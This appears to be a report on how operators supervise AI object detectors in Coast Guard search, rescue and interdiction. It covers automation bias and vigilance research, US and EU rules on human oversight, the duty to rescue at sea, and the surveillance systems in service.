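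Pilots with the aid that missed faults spent less time looking at the ground because they were checking the system gauges themselves. Pilots with the aid that raised false alerts were slower to look when an alert came. Both results fit the theory, but the first group could only adjust because they found out that the aid was missing faults. An operator at sea could learn within an hour that a detector raises too many false alarms, but could work with it for years without learning how many people it misses, because probably nobody will ever tell the operator about a swimmer they both missed.

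False alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. In one mine-detection experiment, raising an automatic aid's false-alarm rate did not change how much people trusted it, though people who say they trust an aid may still be slow to act on it. In a study by Deza and colleagues, observers using an imperfect detector raised fewer false alarms of their own. An occasional wrong box that takes a second to dismiss may do little damage. The risk is greater with a detector whose precision is 5%, because an operator who rejected every mark without looking would be right 95% of the time.

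### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly with traditional AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

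*Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the 2024 analysis, reports that a person and an AI together usually outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone in decision tasks, such as deciding whether a mark is a swimmer. The analysis found no overall gain or loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

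An October 2026 update reached a similar result with almost entirely different experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The first figure comes from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, and the second from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had also tested the AI alone. The combination did relatively better when the person and the AI divided the work. The update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, so the 2024 analysis is more relevant to detectors. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only a small part of their work.

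Whether a rescue crew should expect a gain therefore depends partly on whether people are better than the software at finding someone in the water. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) cites earlier work in which people outperformed software at spotting people in aerial rescue images. The recall that Ning and Vandewalle measured was also low, so a person could do much better. But a detector that does worse than a fresh observer may still do better than the same observer two hours later, and much better than nobody when there is more video than people can watch.

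Averaging both kinds of error can also be misleading for search and rescue. A combination that finds five more swimmers per 100 but produces 20 more false alarms would score worse under many methods, but most rescue planners would want it.

Dividing the work between the detector and the crew seems promising. The detector could scan a wide strip of sea while an observer searches a different area by eye. The evidence that dividing the work helps is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments. Still, it would partly avoid the problem, described in the section on search theory, of two searchers missing the same people.

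### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having people search an image before they see the detector's marks has the clearest support as a way to catch targets the detector leaves unmarked. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had people search mammograms for rare cancers. Some saw the computer's marks immediately, and others only after searching. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. In a separate experiment, few people chose to see the marks when given the option. An agency that wants its operators to search first and then see the marks would therefore have to build that order into the display.

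A mammogram doesn't change while someone examines it, so this remedy is easiest to copy for stored images, such as satellite pictures or drone footage that analysts review after a flight. For live video, the software could wait a second or two before showing its boxes. If a swimmer is in view for only three seconds, the software must also provide a replay or a saved still.

Adding known test targets also helps people find rare ones, within limits. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among 11 offset Ls, with a T present in 10% of trials. In the experimental sessions, they added 50 trials with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones. Some students did these extra trials in a block in the middle, where half had a target, while others had them scattered throughout, all with a target. Both methods raised the share of rare targets that students found in the ordinary trials, and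 false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. Students also took longer to decide there was no target, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

The benefit depended on what the test targets looked like. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the test trials. Tests with orange lifejackets might therefore do little to help people spot swimmers in dark clothing, and could even draw attention away from them. A later experiment suggested that the tests work because they make targets seem more common, not because of the feedback alone. Adding 50 scattered test targets raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Software would have to insert a great many false swimmers into real search video to have a similar effect.

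Airports already use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. On a live search, the operator would need to learn at once that a target was false, before anyone turned the aircraft. The students saw feedback for three seconds, as long as the swimmer in the earlier example stayed in view. Inserting targets during transit flights or into recorded video would be safer. Another option is ordinary double-checking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image.

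Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Baker and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of a second reader depends largely on what that person sees. If both readers see the same wrong cue, the second opinion adds little, so the second reader should view the image without the detector's marks or the first reader's answer. This requires another trained person, and a small aircraft may not have room for one.

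Good evidence supports giving operators breaks, although most of it comes from simple laboratory tasks. Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would require two operators for each screen. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment with shorter breaks, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. An aircraft flying at 90 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile in 30 seconds, so someone else would have to watch during the break, or the operator would have to review the recording.

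There is no agreed number of feeds that one operator can watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. It also describes several in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline. They still missed signals throughout, so steady performance isn't necessarily good. The time needed to check alerts sets a firmer limit. In the earlier example, 36 alerts an hour took 12 minutes to check. Checking the alerts from five such feeds would take the whole hour, leaving no time to look at unmarked water.

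Confidence scores can help ration that time. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system with one operator, several drones and two confidence thresholds. Above the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to approve or reject the target. Between the two, it takes a closer look and sends the operator an alert that expires. If the closer look doesn't raise the score enough, the drone dismisses the object, whether or not the operator has had time to see it. On a busy flight, weaker detections may therefore get no human review, and a half-submerged swimmer is quite likely to be among them.

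The evidence for showing the score to the operator is indirect. *The message matters* reports that changing the wording of a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people did better after reading that the computer could be wrong. Neither result shows that a score such as 0.62 beside a box would help. The score also appears only beside objects the detector has marked, so the operator gets no warning about a person the detector missed.

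Becker and colleagues list experiments that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not looked at, made them wait before answering, or split the image into two halves. Filming people as they searched made them better overall, but the effect remained.

### From the laboratory to an aircraft or cutter

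Researchers have found the low-prevalence effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and the vigilance decrement was first noticed among military radar operators. The direction of these effects therefore probably carries over to a Coast Guard crew, but their size is much less certain. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes how baggage screeners develop their skill over many hours of practice, and a sensor operator with years of flying will know what a whitecap looks like far better than a student would. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants, which also suggests that numbers from one group may not apply to another.

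Conditions at sea are also harsher than in most laboratory studies. The aircraft vibrates, the horizon moves, and the crew may have been awake since before dawn. Targets are far rarer than the 1% or 10% in most experiments, and extrapolating from those rates to one swimmer in several days of flying would be guesswork. However, search crews have an advantage over baggage screeners. They usually know that someone is missing and have a description, while a screener rarely has any reason to suspect a particular bag. Clock-test participants who expected extra skips did no better, but that result may not apply to crews trying to save a life.

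For drug interdiction, the experiments with wrong cues are more relevant than those with rare targets. Intelligence may already have narrowed the search, so that a fair share of the marked boats are smuggling drugs, and the danger is that an officer agrees with a wrong mark. Baker and colleagues' results give good reason to worry about this, especially in the dark. But their participants had to choose between two answers, whereas an officer can usually wait, move closer or ask for another source. The officer's situation is more like the participants' when there are only a few seconds to decide, or when the second source started from the same mark.

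*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports a survey of maritime professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Respondents were generally positive about the technology but worried about its reliability, depending on it too much and losing their own expertise. The survey measured only attitudes, and people who worry about overreliance may still rely too much on a detector at the end of a long flight.

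The Coast Guard could measure the effect directly by adding one comparison to its planned field experiments. Crews would fly past the same hidden manikins with the detector's boxes either shown or switched off, and testers would separately record the targets that the detector missed. If the boxes make people search less carefully, crews should find fewer of these missed targets when the boxes are shown. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 80% would take about 290 passes in each condition on which the detector missed the target. Testers could reduce the flying by replaying recorded video to crews on the ground with some of the boxes removed.

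## What the written rules require of the human operator

The main US and European rules require someone competent to supervise an AI system, but they let agencies decide how well that person has to perform. None sets a minimum recall, a maximum watch length or a limit on how many video feeds one operator may monitor. The rules' exclusions also matter at sea because the same camera can serve a rescue service, a police force and a navy. The much older duty to rescue people in distress applies whether or not anyone uses software.

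### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the US president, sets the rules for AI in civil agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), replaced the Biden administration's rules. The memorandum's strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

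A detector that finds people in the water fits this definition if crews rely on its marks to decide where to look. Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and movements of craft that could seriously injure someone. For law enforcement, the list includes identifying criminal suspects and tracking private "vehicles" over time in public spaces. The tracking item may not cover boats, because another item mentions "vehicles or craft".

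For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world;
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and poor performance;
- train and assess its operators periodically;
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
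- offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The training requirement is the most specific about the operator. Training must cover the particular system and prepare operators to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks, so a general course on AI would not be enough. An operator can hardly manage the risk of missed swimmers without knowing roughly how often the detector misses them, but the memorandum does not explicitly require agencies to provide that figure.

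The oversight requirement is much vaguer, since "suitable" could mean anything from approving every mark to glancing at a screen. Appeals are of little use here because a swimmer the detector missed cannot appeal, and a fishing crew can complain about a boarding only after it has happened.

Missed detections get some attention. Vought includes cases in which a system "silently declines to take an action" when explaining how AI creates risk. A drone does this when it discards a frame with a swimmer in it. However, agencies have no separate duty to check what the software discards. They could do this as part of monitoring, for example by having someone review a random sample of unmarked video each month.

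The agency does most of the checking itself. Its chief AI officer oversees compliance, and OMB can ask for the documents. Vought encourages agencies to have the official responsible for a mission's results accept the risk. That official probably understands the mission best, but may also want the tool most. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the family of a swimmer who was missed could not bring a claim based on it alone.

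Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. There are two main ways to avoid the full requirements:

- **Pilots.** A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part, which someone in the water obviously can't do.
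- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

The memorandum does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon.

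### The Coast Guard's entry in the inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes the Coast Guard and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed two AI uses at the Coast Guard and 75 at CBP in December 2024. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that by January 2026 CBP had 83 of the department's 238 uses. The department's law enforcement uses included an AI-enabled autonomous underwater vehicle.

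One Coast Guard entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, "FLIR 280 HD", was a tool for detecting people in distress in the water. The department rated it high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had retired it by July 2026. The name suggests a camera from Teledyne FLIR, and the Coast Guard proposed a testing agreement with that company in 2025.

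The January inventory listed the tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, but their duration is supposed to be "limited", and sixteen months is a long time for one. The Coast Guard may have retired the tool because it didn't meet the April deadline, because the trial had ended or because the agency had found something better, so the retirement is not evidence that the detector performed badly.

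DHS also excludes from the inventory national security systems, intelligence agencies and research that it has not deployed in a real-world setting, so a trial with moored manikins might never appear. The DHS inspector general found that the department had at first omitted 66 uses from its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) created a consolidated category for uses that rely on off-the-shelf commercial products, so that agencies would not have to report each one separately. A detector that affects whether a crew finds a swimmer would be a poor fit for that category, even if the agency had bought it off the shelf.

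Even a complete list of uses would reveal little about reliability without performance figures. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found performance metrics for only 16% of the uses developed by contractors. CBP released even less about risks in the 2024 inventory. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* points out that CBP gave the same stock statement for about a third of DHS's deployed uses that affected rights or safety, saying that it had identified and mitigated the risks but that the details might be sensitive.

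### The dispute over human review

The department often gives an AI tool a lower rating because a person makes the final decision. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active high-impact uses in January 2026 and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that the department had decided were not. For most of those 46, the department's reason was that the tool supported a decision but was not its principal basis. The rating matters because the minimum practices are mandatory only for high-impact uses.

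The department's reasoning is convincing in some cases. DHS cites software that checks whether an applicant's photo is good enough to print on a work permit card. The software immediately warns the applicant about a poor photo, and the applicant can choose whether to replace it. The decision on the permit does not depend on the software. A mistake is easy to notice and does the applicant little harm.

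A CBP system that picks out people, animals and vehicles at the border is harder to justify. Under the previous OMB memorandum, the department decided that the system did not affect rights, because an agent reviews the output before making a decision. Just Security objects that the system's whole purpose is to start a process of finding, stopping and detaining people. It also argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, and that people tend to defer to automated output.

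Other critics focus on how the department explains its ratings. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that "principal basis" is "a pretty high definitional bar". In July 2026, CBP lowered the rating of a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about managing the tool's risks. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling of the changed entries.

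Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't justify a lower rating merely by pointing to a human reviewer. According to a footnote, however, AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. An agency therefore still has to work out how much the decision depends on the software.

One way to tell whether an alert is the main reason for an action is to ask what the person would have done without it. If an agent would never have looked at a stretch of coast without the alert, then the alert is the main reason for going there. It may not be the main reason for an arrest, because the agent sees the people first. At sea, though, the trip can end with armed officers stopping a boat. The critics have the stronger case when officers act before they have evidence of their own.

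Human review is also less useful in search and rescue than in law enforcement, because checking a detector's marks doesn't help the people it missed, who may drown. If the operator sees only the detector's output, the decision not to look closer rests entirely on that output. Rating the Coast Guard's swimmer detector as high-impact was therefore sensible, even if someone checked every mark.

### Directive 3000.09 and weapons

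Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

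The phrase allows a commander to exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, without a person having to approve every shot. A ship's defensive gun might then fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor on the loop supervises it.

The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets and cue the operator to them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval.

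A detector that only cues a person therefore falls outside most of the directive. If it runs on an unarmed surveillance drone, the directive does not apply, even if an officer later uses its video to choose a target for another aircraft. If it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the military must test the system realistically, train its operators and give them an interface they can readily understand. The operator must also decide which target to engage.

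The directive does not specify how much evidence the operator needs to select a target. An operator who selects a boat because of a "go-fast boat" label has formally selected the target, even though the label doesn't indicate whether the boat is smuggling. Because people tend to follow wrong cues, as Baker and colleagues found, requiring a human to select the target is a weak safeguard if that person has little other evidence. Other law and the military's rules of engagement govern whether firing is legal.

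### Which rules cover the Coast Guard

The Coast Guard is always one of the US armed forces, but it normally belongs to DHS. It moves to the Navy only if the president orders the move or Congress directs it when declaring war. While in DHS, it follows M-25-21, which is why its swimmer detector appeared in DHS's inventory. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Defense Department's own components.

The rule that applies depends on what the detector is connected to as well as who owns it:

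| Use of the detector | Main US rule on the AI |
|---|---|
| A Coast Guard camera finds swimmers | M-25-21, with all the minimum practices if the use is high-impact |
| The same detector is a component of a national security system | Outside M-25-21; other national security policies apply |
| A Navy drone cues the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09, without senior approval |
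| A Navy weapon selects and engages targets by itself | Directive 3000.09, normally with senior approval |

M-25-21's safeguards could stop applying to a Coast Guard detector when the service connects it to a military command network, though the operator might see no difference on the screen. Directive 3000.09 still wouldn't apply, because the detector isn't a weapon.

Coast Guard boarding teams also sail on Navy ships. If a Navy detector marks a boat and a Coast Guard team boards it, the Defense Department is responsible for the software and the Coast Guard for the boarding. Vought applies the minimum practices to Defense Department AI outside national security systems, but exempts the department from listing its AI uses. The boarding officer may therefore rely on a detector that has no public entry or rating.

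### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what the person in charge must be able to do. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
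- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An officer who can in theory reject any mark but receives more marks than they have time to check arguably lacks that support.

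Naming automation bias in law is useful, but making operators aware of it may not change much by itself, just as urging people to be attentive did not help in the vigilance experiments. A display that makes operators search the image before it shows the AI's detection boxes would be a more convincing way to comply, though the Act does not require one.

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and its high-risk categories do not clearly cover every maritime use. The border control category includes software for detecting, recognising or identifying people, so a detector that looks for migrants in a dinghy would normally qualify. The law enforcement category covers uses such as profiling suspects and judging the reliability of evidence, but does not mention finding boats in images, so software that only marks possible smuggling vessels may fall outside it.

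The Act's high-risk list also covers rescue only in part. It includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them. Software that ranks distress reports would qualify, but a detector that only draws boxes around swimmers might not. The same detector could therefore be high-risk on a border patrol aircraft but not on a lifeboat service's drone, even though a miss would be just as serious.

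The Act also has its own version of the American dispute over human review. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. A company would have a weak case for exempting a detector that chooses which images the officer sees, even if it argued that marking possible people is preparatory because the officer decides what to do. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

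The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. If a navy also uses its detector for rescue or law enforcement, the Act covers that use. A rule based on use suits shared equipment better than one based on who owns the aircraft, although a navy could still struggle to separate the two uses on a single flight.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as border control and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance. A European border agency can therefore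 buy a detector now without yet having to meet Article 14.

### The duty to rescue

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a ship's master who receives information "from any source" that people are in distress must go to their assistance at full speed if able to help. A master who can't help, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. The duty applies regardless of the people's nationality, their status, or the circumstances in which the ship finds them, so it includes suspected smugglers whose boat is sinking.

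The relevant chapter of SOLAS exempts warships and government ships on non-commercial service from this rule, but encourages them to follow it. US law likewise exempts public vessels from the master's duty to assist, and states that the Coast Guard "may" rescue people in distress. Governments have separate duties under the 1979 International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue. When the responsible authorities learn that someone is, or appears to be, in distress at sea, they must take urgent steps to make sure help is provided.

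Neither convention mentions computer vision, but "any source" is broad enough to include a detector. Rescue centres already respond to automatic alerts from emergency beacons, which can switch on automatically when a ship sinks. Beacon alerts are often false too, and centres still have to check them.

A beacon is designed to signal distress, whereas a detector only identifies the kind of object. Far from shore, a correct detection of a person in the water is strong evidence of distress. An open boat is much weaker evidence, since the people aboard may be fishing.

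The search and rescue convention divides emergencies into phases based partly on the degree of doubt. The uncertainty phase requires only doubt about someone's safety, while the distress phase requires reasonable certainty of grave and imminent danger. If only 5% of a detector's marks are real people, an unchecked mark does not meet the distress standard by itself, but it can justify the uncertainty phase, and a second look is reasonable.

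The EU rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, its border agency, give more detail on what to consider when judging whether a boat is in distress. The factors include the number of people aboard relative to the boat's type and condition, whether it has enough fuel and water, whether it has safety equipment, and the weather. Under the rules, a request for help must not be the only factor. An image can show some of this, such as an overcrowded dinghy or a lack of lifejackets, so an operator may have enough information to treat a boat as in distress even if nobody aboard has called.

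It is less clear when an authority has "received" an alert that nobody has read. If a mark appears in a command centre and the watchstander ignores it, the authority would struggle to argue that it knew nothing. If the software on a drone discards a low-scoring mark before sending anything, no person has received information, so it is hard to say that the duty to respond has begun. The government could still be at fault for running an inadequate rescue service, but that would be harder to prove.

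This gives agencies a bad incentive to raise the threshold, since they would then have fewer alerts to answer for. If agencies kept the full video and the low-scoring marks, investigators could check afterwards whether the detector had found someone but the software had discarded the mark. Agencies also need rules for how long a mark can wait for review and who takes over when the operator is busy.

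## Systems in service for surveillance and rescue

Agencies have put detection software into service faster than they have published figures on how well it works. Contractors often own and fly the aircraft, so the first person to see an image may not work for the agency that has to act on it. These are the main systems that the US Coast Guard uses, has tried or is building:

| System | What is automated | Who checks and acts | Results in public announcements |
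|---|---|---|---|
| ScanEagle drone | Finding objects in daylight video, if the drone carries ViDAR | Contractors fly it; the cutter's crew analyses the data and acts | Up to 1,000 square miles scanned per flight hour |
| V-BAT drone | Flight | Contractors fly it; the cutter's crew acts | Met all key requirements in four days of flight tests |
| AI-ris camera on the cutter Campbell | Identifying and tracking objects | Presumably the cutter's crew | Installation only |
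| Minotaur | Combining detections from many sensors | Aircrews, cutter crews and watchstanders | Description of functions only |
| Saildrone Voyager vessel | Collision avoidance and some navigation | Remote pilots control it; command centres use its data | Area and dates of operation |
| Coastal Sentinel | Combining data and flagging threats (planned) | Watchstanders | None yet, as development starts in fiscal 2027 |

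### Drones launched from cutters

ScanEagle is a small fixed-wing drone that takes off from a catapult on a National Security Cutter and lands by catching a hanging rope with its wing tip. Its maker, Insitu, sent a team of four and usually three aircraft with each ship, according to Seapower (2020). The team ran the whole system, and the cutter's crew analyzed the sensor data and acted on it. A swimmer could therefore be missed if either the contractor's operator or, later, the ship's officers dismissed the image.

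Automatic detection depended on which sensor the drone carried that day. *sUAS for NSC continues accelerated production schedule* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2020) reproduces a Coast Guard description of the options: a thermal camera for night and poor visibility, a telescopic camera for distant targets, and ViDAR for automatic detection in daylight video. On a night search with only the thermal camera, the operator probably had to find everything without automatic detection.

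The National Academies committee heard that the first deployments, on the cutter Stratton, were highly successful. The drone could scan 75 miles on either side of the ship, which roughly doubled the area under surveillance, and cover up to 1,000 square miles per flight hour. A drone flying at 70 miles an hour would have to scan a strip 14 miles wide to do that. The manual's sweep width for a helicopter crew looking for a person in the water is about a tenth of a mile. The 1,000 square mile figure may therefore be realistic for finding ships, but almost certainly not for finding people in the water.

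In June 2024, the Coast Guard chose a successor, the V-BAT, which takes off and lands vertically. Shield AI owns and operates the drones until 2029 for up to $198.1 million, according to the Coast Guard's announcement, *Coast Guard awards contract to procure cutter-based unmanned aircraft system capability*. The drones must be fully automated in flight and able to fly at least 12 hours a day. The equipment must also support detection, classification and identification for all of the cutter's missions, but the announcement does not specify whether software or a person does the detecting.

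Twelve hours is a long time to watch a screen. Mackworth's half-hour shifts would require two people per screen, which a team as small as ScanEagle's would struggle to provide while also launching, flying and repairing the aircraft. The Coast Guard could help by setting, and preferably publishing, a maximum watch length for the contractor's operators.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard completes operational testing for new UAS capability* reports that the V-BAT completed its operational tests on the cutters Midgett and Stone in July 2025. Shield AI announced a score of 100% on every key requirement after four days of flights from Midgett, according to Seapower (2025). That is good evidence that the aircraft can operate from a cutter. It is little evidence of how often swimmers would be missed unless the requirements included a detection rate, and four days would be a short time to measure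 one.

By September 2025 the drone was in regular use. Wiley (2026) reports in *U.S. Coast Guard Cutter Kimball concludes 4-month Alaska Patrol* that the crew used it for several fisheries boardings, with Shield AI's contractors aboard. The boarding team could check what the drone had shown them but could not tell whether it had missed anything.

### The camera on the Campbell

Some detectors are installed on ships rather than drones. In December 2022, the Boston company Sea Machines Robotics installed AI-ris, a system that identifies and tracks objects in camera images, on the 270-foot cutter Campbell before a patrol. According to MarineLink's *Sea Machines Installs AI-ris Computer Vision Product on a USCG Cutter* (2022), the Coast Guard wanted to evaluate computer vision for autonomous navigation, collision avoidance and target detection.

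A system could do well at the first two and still be poor at finding people. To avoid a collision, a cutter needs to detect objects, mainly ahead, that are big enough to damage it or be damaged by it, whereas a rescue crew needs to find a person's head in the water in any direction.

The company also expected to improve the software with the crew's feedback. Sailors can see and report a box drawn around a wave, but they can report a missed object only if someone notices it by eye or on radar. Their feedback will therefore tend to reduce false alarms more than misses, and could add misses if the developers respond by raising the threshold. The 2022 announcement came before the patrol, so it contains no results.

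### Minotaur and Project Minerva

Minotaur, the mission system on the Coast Guard's aircraft, collects detections from those aircraft, a handful of cutters and national AIS feeds. When a sensor detects a vessel, Minotaur determines whether another sensor has already reported it. *How the Coast Guard is transforming data into action at sea* (Remmers and Nasitka, 2025) describes upgrades that will add many more cutters, cameras on shore and uncrewed craft. Murray adds that the service wants Minotaur to be its main database of vessel tracks. Watchstanders see the results on a map display called Sextant. MyCG, the service's news site, reports that Sextant is in command centres across the Coast Guard.

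Matching a vessel in a satellite image to a known vessel is difficult. Remmers and Nasitka give the example of a cutter in Alaska that receives an alert about a foreign fishing vessel that has not broadcast its position for more than 48 hours. A satellite image shows "a similar looking vessel" heading for US fishing grounds. At 10 knots, a vessel can travel 480 nautical miles in 48 hours, so in open water it could be anywhere in an area of more than 700,000 square nautical miles, which may contain many vessels of that type. The match is a good reason to investigate, and the cutter's crew can read the name on the hull when they arrive.

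The map can make such a match look more certain than it is. If the software joins the two reports into one track, the watchstander may see a single symbol with the first vessel's name and history attached to the second vessel. In a search, software that wrongly merges reports of a drifting boat with those of a passing one could remove the drifting boat from the map. Watchstanders could catch these errors more easily if they could open a track and see which sensor supplied each point and when.

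They also need that information to judge whether two flags on the same boat are independent. The second may be only a copy of the first, passed back through another agency's system, and so add no new evidence.

Minotaur is part of Project Minerva, the Coast Guard's effort to connect its sensors, databases and crews. Minerva's managers want to move from "patrol and interdict" to "target and interdict", as Remmers and Nasitka (2025) put it in *How new sensor technology is improving operational decisions*. Cutters would spend less time searching for vessels and more time going to those that sensors have already detected. This would save fuel and crew time, but crews that go only where the system sends them will find fewer of the boats and people it missed.

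Minerva's computer vision is more developed for boats than for people. In July 2025, the service and its partners were still working to detect "smaller, harder-to-detect objects including people, debris, and contraband", according to Murray.

The project is also testing hyperspectral cameras, which split light into many narrow bands and can distinguish materials by how they reflect it. A lifejacket and a patch of foam that look alike in an ordinary image might look quite different in these bands. Remmers and Nasitka write that the technology can identify vessels and materials even through haze, darkness or cloud. It would be surprising if it worked through thick cloud, which blocks visible and infrared light, so that claim needs a separate test.

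Minerva's planners would also like to send SAROPS search patterns directly to a boat's autopilot or an aircraft's navigation system. This would eliminate errors from copying positions down over the radio, and the coxswain or aircraft commander would stay in the loop by reviewing the pattern before starting. However, the coxswain could judge only whether the route was safe and sensible, because the boat's screen would not show whether the pattern was based on an inflated detection rate.

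A related plan could do more for oversight by having boats and aircraft automatically report their positions, detections and the area they had searched. A watchstander could then tell searched water from water no sensor had covered, which a map of detections alone cannot show. The map of searched areas would still need to use the right sweep width for the missing object.

### Coastal Sentinel and the watchstander

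Coastal Sentinel is the Coast Guard's planned replacement for its separate command and surveillance systems. It will combine data from drones, radars, cameras and other agencies in one live map, and absorb Sextant and Minotaur. Development of the first phase begins at Sector San Diego in fiscal year 2027, which started in October 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coastal Sentinel*. Other districts will follow.

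On its page of expected benefits, the U.S. Coast Guard says AI will cut out clutter, spot threats "instantly", and translate calls and take notes for watchstanders. These are goals for software that is still at an early stage, and the page gives no error rates. Deciding what counts as clutter also takes judgement. A faint return that disappears and comes back may be a wave or a half-sunk boat, and a filter that removes it makes a decision the watchstander might have wanted to make.

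The translation and notes could affect a rescue as much as the images do. Since the 2026 policy change, coordinators have evaluated each case on all its circumstances, so a mistranslated sentence about how much water is in a boat could change the response. Keeping the original recording next to the AI's notes would let the coordinator check for such errors.

Captain Patrick Thomas, who heads the division responsible for the U.S. Coast Guard's digital infrastructure, told AFCEA for *The U.S. Coast Guard's Major Modernization Moves* (2026) that watch centres typically have junior staff, so the service must think about how to present much more information to them. He also wanted computers near the sensors to trim the data before sending it, because the communication links have limited capacity. Operators would then see only what the detector selects, and a junior watchstander would have little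 experience and only part of the data with which to question that selection.

Commander Jonathan White, who works on the service's cloud and data systems, said he wanted AI so well integrated that "you don't even know the AI is there". That is a reasonable aim for filling in forms, but it would be a mistake for detection, because a watchstander who doesn't know that software has filtered the picture has no reason to wonder what it removed. Such a system would also make it hard to satisfy the European rule that operators must stay aware of automation bias.

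### The office that moves systems into service

In 2020, the National Academies committee recommended that the Coast Guard develop a strategy for uncrewed systems, appoint a senior official to promote it, create a program office, study funding, and experiment more systematically, possibly with dedicated field units. The committee's chair told Congress in *Testimony of Heidi C. Perry* (2025) that the Coast Guard had issued a strategic plan in 2023 and set up a Robotics and Autonomous Systems office in August 2025.

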